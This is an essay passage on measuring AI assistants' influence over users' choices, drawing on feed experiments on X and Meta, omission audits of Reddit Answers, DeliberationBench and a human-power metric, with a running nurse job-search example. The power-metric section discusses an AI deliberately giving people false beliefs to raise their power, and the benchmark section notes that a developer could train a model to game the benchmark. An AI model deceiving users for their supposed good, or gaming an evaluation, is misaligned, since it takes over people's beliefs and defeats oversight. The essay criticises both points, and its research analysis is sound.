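AI search tools' answers to open questions are harder to audit than their summaries of a single article. An auditor can check a summary against the article to see what was left out, but an answer about a disputed policy has no single source to check against. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that search engines typically display a range of sources, while a chatbot gives one answer that seems complete and makes less popular views hard to find. This is an argument about design, and the paper does not measure how many views users miss.

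These audits can show that an assistant leaves something out, but not whether anyone thinks or acts differently as a result, because none of them followed the people who might read the answers. Someone who gets a refusal can try another system, and someone who gets an incomplete answer might hear the rest from a friend.

### Changing a real feed

Social media researchers have tested the effect on users directly by changing what people see on a service they already use. In 2023, the platform X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which reordered posts and added some from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965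 people.

About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the algorithm was switched on for some people and off for others. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept their existing feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finding the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
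| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The changes from switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off were. Across all the questions about policies and current events combined, switching it on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect that seemed to come from Republicans and independents. Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt toward one party than the other (*affective polarization*).

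The algorithm showed people more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organizations. Some users responded by following conservative activists. Because a chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows, these changes would still affect what users saw if they went back to it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched to it.

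Nobody told these users to follow an activist, so a compliance-based measure would not detect the influence on them. Once they had followed one, their own choices kept the influence going without the algorithm. The chronological feed is therefore a poor baseline for anyone who has used the algorithm, since it includes accounts that the algorithm introduced. The nurse's "initial" salary estimate was a poor baseline for a similar reason, because she made it after reading the assistant's summary.

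The experiment offers only indirect evidence that switching the algorithm off does not reverse its effects, because it never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who lost the algorithm had long used it, while those who gained it had earlier chosen to avoid it. Gauthier and colleagues found the same contrast between the two groups after adjusting for age, education and other differences, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways that a survey misses, such as a stronger wish for control. A better test would switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then switch it off for half the group.

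### The earlier null results

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran a similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram. According to Gauthier and colleagues, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reviews two related experiments from the same period. One showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, the other showed them fewer reshared posts, and neither reduced polarized attitudes.

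The results from X and Meta are more consistent than they first appear. The Meta researchers only tested removing the algorithm, and removing it on X also had no effect. In both studies, changing the feed did not alter affective polarization. The X study also tested switching the algorithm on, and it asked about current events, where opinions may be less settled than party loyalty. If people had already followed the accounts that Facebook's algorithm favored, removing it in 2020 would have come too late to show its influence. That remains a hypothesis about Facebook, since the platforms differ and the Meta experiment did not test switching the algorithm on for the first time.

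People who left Facebook did change somewhat. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating accounts in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes the accounts people follow as well as the algorithm, so these results fit the explanation from X. But it also removes everything else about Facebook, including the time people spend on it.

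Reordering a feed can change affective polarization when researchers target the posts most likely to affect it. In an experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to reorder the algorithmic feed without turning the algorithm off and without the company's help. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that raising posts in the feed that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility toward the other party increased affective polarization, and lowering them reduced it. This supports the laboratory findings on search rankings in a setting where people were reading their own feeds.

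*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended this method to Facebook, X and Reddit, with five alternative ranking systems. Four were designed to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Of ten outcomes that the researchers had chosen in advance, three changed significantly: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there. Political knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. So a platform's choice of ranking affects users' attitudes, but even a system designed to change a particular attitude may fail to do so.

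### One omission, studied three ways

If an assistant never mentioned tenants' unions to people who asked about a rent increase, the company's logs could still be full of conversations with satisfied users who had accurate beliefs about their leases and negotiated with their landlords as they wished. A rater applying Sharma and colleagues' scales would have no reason to flag these conversations. The logs would, however, show how many people ask about rent increases, which outsiders cannot easily find out.

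An auditor could find the omission by checking the assistant's answers against a list of a tenant's options, such as a housing charity's guide. The consensus method would miss it if other assistants also left out unions. Even if the auditor found the omission, the audit would not show whether mentioning unions would have led any of these tenants to join one, since they might all have known about unions already.

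To find that out, a researcher could randomly give some users a version of the assistant that mentions unions. If 5% of those users joined a union, compared with 2% of the rest, M would be 0.03. If the logs showed that 200,000 people a month ask about rent increases, the omission would be keeping about 6,000 people a month out of a union. But the researcher would have to think to count union memberships. A study that measured only satisfaction could easily find no difference, just as Gauthier and colleagues would have found no political effect if they had asked only about party loyalty and affective polarization.

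Access may be the largest practical difference between studying feeds and studying assistants. Gauthier and colleagues could study X independently because it happened to offer two feeds, but assistants have no setting that turns off their own selection of what to include in an answer. To study an assistant, outside researchers would need the company's cooperation or a browser extension that edits answers before users read them.

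## Measures that could detect this power, and what each misses

A researcher with full access to an assistant would still have to decide what to measure. A good measure should detect an assistant that hides the two best jobs from the nurse, and one that makes her care more about pay by bringing up salaries for weeks. It should not flag an assistant that tells her about a better job she had missed. None of the candidate measures meets all three requirements alone.

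### Comparing users with other people

The simplest measure is the share of an assistant's users who choose a certain job minus the share who choose it in a comparison group. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, this difference estimates Dahl's M. M captures the effects of both agenda control and preference-shaping but doesn't separate them, and it also includes nurses who changed their choice only because they learned something useful.

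Comparing users of two different AI systems misses any influence the systems have in common, though both groups are easy to find. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* argues that popular chatbots answer the same question in similar ways because companies use overlapping data and similar training methods. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, six chatbots shifted Americans' opinions on policy relative to a control group, but the researchers found no reliable differences between the six. If they had only compared the chatbots with each other, they would have found almost no influence.

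A comparison group without AI avoids this problem, but the difference between the groups then includes every effect of using an assistant, such as the extra time people spend thinking. Giving both groups the same assistant with different instructions isolates the effect of one feature, but it misses any influence that both versions share.

### Checking what the assistant left out

An auditor can detect agenda control directly by comparing the list people are shown with a full list from another source. The auditor can count the missing options, check whether they have something in common, and ask people to rank the full list to see what they lost. Allu and Kagan could make this comparison because they had built their catalog from Ticketmaster's listings for New York. They also checked that the same query returned the same events in every interface, so comparing the chatbot's replies with the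 menus' search results would have found no hidden options. The narrowing came from what people thought to type, so an auditor has to study users' requests as well as the replies.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, did something similar for text by studying Reddit Answers, a feature that answers questions using discussions on the forum site Reddit. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 communities, including one for career guidance, and submitted each question three times. They collected the complete discussions behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments, and compared the comments the system used with those it did not use.

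The system strongly favored comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use formal, directive comments than ones about personal experience, and its rewriting removed much of the first-person language that remained. A nurse who asked what agency work is like might get instructions even though the discussion was mostly other nurses' stories.

This full list was only partly independent of Reddit Answers, because Goyal and colleagues collected the discussions that the system had retrieved. They could see which comments it ignored within those discussions, but not most of the discussions it never found. The answers also varied between runs, mainly because the system retrieved different discussions. An auditor who finds a job missing from one answer should therefore repeat the request many times and report how often the job appears. Even if the omission is random, most people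 who ask only once will not see a job that appears in one answer out of ten.

When an assistant does the searching, the list of results shown to the user is harder to define. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) illustrates this with Adobe Express, a design app with both an ordinary search gallery and an assistant. The usual measures of search quality rely on users seeing ranked results and acting on them. In an assistant, the results go to the model first, the user may act on them several sessions later, and the outcome depends on both the results and information already in the model.

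Rephrased requests can mean something different in chat than in ordinary search, where they might suggest that the results were bad. Chat users rephrased their requests more often than gallery users (44.4% compared with 33.1%), which Liang and colleagues attribute to people refining what the assistant had made. They propose keeping records that link each search to what happened later. In the nurse's case, an auditor would need records of the jobs that were open, the jobs the search tool returned to the model, and the jobs the model mentioned to her. A company that saves only the conversation has only the last of these.

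### Asking before and again later

A researcher can measure preference-shaping, which a list check can't detect, by recording nurses' preferences before and after they use the assistant and subtracting the change among nurses who don't use it. Suppose the average weight that users put on pay rises from 0.3 to 0.7, while the average for other nurses rises by 0.1 over the same months because rents went up. The estimated effect of the assistant is then 0.3.

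Questions that test for preference-shaping should be about invented jobs with stated pay and distance from family. A nurse who has only learned that a certain hospital pays well should answer these the same way as before, but if she now cares more about pay, her answers will change. If the researcher asks about real jobs instead, a change caused by useful information will look like preference-shaping.

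Measuring opinions both immediately after a conversation and after a delay helps, because a shift that fades, like the one in Rahman and colleagues' study, can still affect a decision made before it fades. *DeliberationBench* measured opinions only right after the conversation, so it could not show whether the changes lasted.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions that cancel out. In *DeliberationBench*, opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to a chatbot about policy, although the difference from the control group narrowly missed statistical significance. Measuring the size of each person's change, regardless of direction, avoids this problem, but people rarely give the same rating twice, so some change would occur even without the chatbot's influence. Participants' ratings of American policies moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale, and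 only a comparison with the control group could show how much of that came from the chatbots.

### Asking whether people endorse the change

Another test is to tell people how they came to have a preference and ask whether they still hold it. The result is the share who give it up, compared with the share in a group that hears an equally long but neutral explanation. One reason to run this test is an argument, cited by Franklin and colleagues, that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because the person cannot correctly understand why she has her new preference. Preferences that come from learning or from deliberately trying to change one's own character pass this test.

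Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they told readers about the promotion. Afterward, most of the steered readers who had kept their book still kept it, either because they endorsed their choice or because the explanation was too weak to reverse the chatbot's influence.

An endorsement test would work well if the assistant had hidden jobs from the nurse, because she would probably want to reconsider once she learned about the two better ones. It is much less reliable if the assistant has changed how she weighs different aspects of a job, because she would judge the explanation using her new preferences. Some people may also drop a preference they were right to adopt because they are annoyed about having been steered. The test also can't establish by itself that the assistant influenced the nurse, because the researcher must already know where her preference came from to explain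 it to her.

Some philosophers would ask what a person would want with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing these conditions already depends on a preference about how to form preferences. Some people, for example, feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. The problem resembles Benton's objection to Lukes's concept of real interests, because the researcher again decides which version of the person to believe.

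### Public deliberation as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (March 2026) compares a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organizers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and AI chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans rate proposals on one topic, talk to one of six models, and rate the proposals again. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and none had instructions to persuade. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead.

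For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated both for the proposals on AI and for those on other policies, but not significantly in the travel group. The researchers conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable. However, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, while the chatbots left it about the same. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that chatbots flatter people more than human opponents do, but they did not test this.

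Deliberation has an advantage as a standard, because people who disagree about taxes can still agree that balanced discussion is a good way to form a view. Deliberation also resembles the "relative autonomy" under which Lukes thought people could identify their own interests. Researchers can observe what people conclude instead of guessing. But someone has to choose the briefing materials, and the researchers acknowledge that no choice is free of bias. They also grant that a chatbot could sometimes influence people better than a deliberative poll would, for example by supplying information the panel never had.

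The benchmark's method of comparison may be a bigger problem. If deliberation raised support for a wealth tax by half a point, a chatbot that gave only the arguments in favor would probably raise support too, and would match the poll on that proposal. Matching the poll by chance across all 65 proposals would be harder, but a developer who knew the results could train a model to do it. The researchers advise against using the benchmark as a training target. A correlation also ignores the overall size of the changes, so a chatbot that moved everyone twice as far would get the same score.

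A mismatch with deliberation is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a match is fairly weak evidence that the influence was benign. The researchers recommend examining large differences one by one and are particularly concerned about any that benefit the model's developer. This standard fits public policy much better than private life. A company could assemble a panel of nurses to discuss how much pay should matter, but there is no reason one nurse's priorities should match the panel's average.

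### Counting the goals a person could reach

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, avoid asking what people want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how well she could attain a wide range of possible goals, whichever she actually has. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of properties that such a measure should have:

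I = log₂ (sum over all goals g of C(g)²)

C(g) is the probability that she would attain goal g if she had it, reduced somewhat for any delay. The exponent could be any number above 1, though they consider 2 the natural choice. An exponent above 1 makes reliable options count for more. With an exponent of 2, someone who could attain either of two goals with certainty has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone who could attain each of four goals with probability 0.5 has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

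If each of the five jobs is a goal and the nurse can be sure of getting any job she knows about, she has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits (ignoring delay). With three jobs on the list she has 1.58 bits, so the assistant has reduced her total by 0.74 bits. This result depends on the model of her behavior. If she were modeled as knowing about every opening, the hidden jobs would still count as attainable and the measure would show no loss.

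The measure also treats all goals alike, so hiding the two worst jobs would count as the same 0.74-bit loss as hiding the two best. Someone also has to decide what counts as a goal. If the only goals were "a hospital job" and "a clinic job", a short list with one of each would count as no loss.

A longer list can score lower, because someone who chooses imperfectly is more likely to pick the wrong option when there are more of them. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, with the exponent at 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β (beta) is how reliably the person picks the option that fits her goal. For a β of 3, this is about 19. The measure can therefore account for useful filtering, unlike a simple count of missing jobs.

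It misses preference-shaping by design. The nurse who chose between P and Q could take either job before and after her weights changed, so she had 1 bit of power both times. It may also miss reliance on a benevolent assistant, because it counts what she can attain given how the AI is likely to act. Guaranteed value would fall in that case, because it assumes the worst case. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming a small chance that the AI will start acting at random or even against people's power.

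The measure is intended mainly as something for an AI to increase. In the 2025 paper's test, set in a small simulated world, a robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside so that a person could pass. It did so in all five training runs without knowing where the person wanted to go.

But both papers warn that an AI maximizing human power might give people false beliefs about what others will do, if that helped them attain more. Suppose nurses could win better shifts by refusing overtime together, but each expects the others to give in. The AI might falsely tell each nurse that all the others had agreed to refuse.

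Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this would be undesirable, since the AI would do it only to increase people's power. That seems too generous, because although the nurses would be better able to get what they want, the AI would have decided what they believed, and Lukes's third dimension covers misleading people for their own good. A possible fix is to penalize the AI for differences between people's beliefs about what others will do and its own predictions. This would discourage the lie about overtime, but not lies about other subjects. A researcher who uses the measure only to study an assistant, without training the assistant to increase it, does not create this incentive to lie.

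### The measures applied to the job search

| Measure | Agenda control: hides the two best jobs | Preference-shaping: raises her weight on pay | Harmless learning: mentions a better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group without AI | Detects it if those nurses find other jobs | Detects a changed choice, but not the cause | Counts it as influence |
| Comparison group with a different AI | Misses it if the other AI hides the same jobs | Misses it if the other AI also stresses pay | Counts it unless the other AI mentions the job too |
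| Shown list against full list | Detects it | Misses it | No alarm |
| Preferences before and after a delay | Misses it | Detects it if it lasts | No alarm if the questions are about invented jobs |
| Endorsement after an explanation | Probably detects it | May miss it, because she judges by her new weights | No alarm |
| Public deliberation | Could detect it if a panel of nurses saw all five jobs | Could detect it if the panel did not move toward pay | No alarm if the panel learns of the job too |
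| Bits of power | Detects it if the model includes what she knows (2.32 to 1.58) | Misses it (1 before and after) | Counts it as a gain (0 to 1) |

Combining a full list with questions about invented jobs, asked before and after, would give the right answer in all three cases. This would work less well for an assistant that summarizes news, because nobody has a full list of the relevant facts.

Combining these results into a single score would be a mistake. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index of the power held by groups such as AI companies, and notes that treating power as one-dimensional is a common error. An assistant that hid jobs but left people's values alone could get the same total as one that showed every job but changed people's values, and the remedies would be quite different.

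### When there is nobody left to compare

Most of these measures need people whom AI has not influenced, and such people are becoming hard to find. Those who still avoid AI may differ from everyone else in ways that surveys don't measure. AI also influences them indirectly, through friends who use it and job advertisements that employers wrote with it. Taking the assistant away from some users does not restore the old baseline either, because they may not regain what they have forgotten or undo the choices it influenced. X's users, for example, kept following the accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

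The deliberative polls have the same problem, because updating them makes them less independent of the AI systems they are used to judge. The 2019 and 2021 polls took place before ChatGPT existed, so they record how people changed their minds without it. But such polls go out of date, and *DeliberationBench* already left out immigration because the relevant information had changed. Many participants in any new poll will have discussed the issues with a chatbot first.

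One way around this is to vary what a system does among people who already use it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's power over its users as

P = the largest value, over all actions f the company could take, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what she would do if the company took action f, dist is the distance between them, and E is the expected value. The measure extends Dahl's comparison from one act by one person to a whole population. It averages the size of each person's change, so opposite changes do not cancel out. Testing any single action gives a lower bound on P, so researchers do not have to find the most powerful one.

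*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the order of search results affects what people click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results each time they searched. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average. The researchers did not need Google's cooperation or a comparison group of people who had never used a search engine.

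However, this method measures how far a company could move people from where they are now, not how far it has already moved them. If years of job searches with AI had taught all nurses to care more about pay, comparing different arrangements of the results would not reveal the change, because the nurses shown each arrangement would be equally affected. To measure past influence, researchers would need records of what people wanted earlier. They can still collect such records in places and professions where few people use assistants yet.

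Hardt and colleagues also find that competition reduces this power. In their model, competition between just two companies offering perfect substitutes can eliminate it for both. That result may not apply to options an assistant leaves out, because the nurse has no reason to switch to a better assistant if she doesn't know hers omitted anything.

### Telling manipulation from education

Suppose a second nurse takes a course on personal finance, thinks hard about her pension, and raises the weight she gives to pay from 0.3 to 0.7. Questions about invented jobs would give the same result for her as for the nurse whose assistant kept bringing up salaries. Both results would be correct, because both nurses' preferences changed. A researcher could not determine which influence was objectionable by measuring the change more precisely.

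*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) treats influence as acceptable unless something specific makes it wrong. It groups the possible reasons under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity, which means serving someone else's interests over those of the person influenced. These categories help a researcher decide which facts to look for, such as whether the nurse knew that the assistant was stressing pay, whether an employer paid for this, and whether she could have turned it off. The answers could all be in the company's instructions, contracts and records.

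But the answers do not settle whether the influence was legitimate. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that secrecy, harm and reduced agency are not always wrong. A robot that hides a stroke patient's true progress deceives her but might help her recover. People also give up some control when they follow a recipe, and nobody objects. How much secrecy matters when the advice is good, and whether an employer's payment taints sensible pension advice, are moral and political questions.

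The draft of the European Union's AI Act that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues quote would ban certain AI techniques that cause someone to take a decision "they would not have taken otherwise". This is almost Dahl's definition of power, and an experiment could test it. But the ban would apply only if the technique was also subliminal, manipulative or deceptive, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Even with a perfect estimate of M, a court would still have to decide whether talking about salaries every evening was manipulation.
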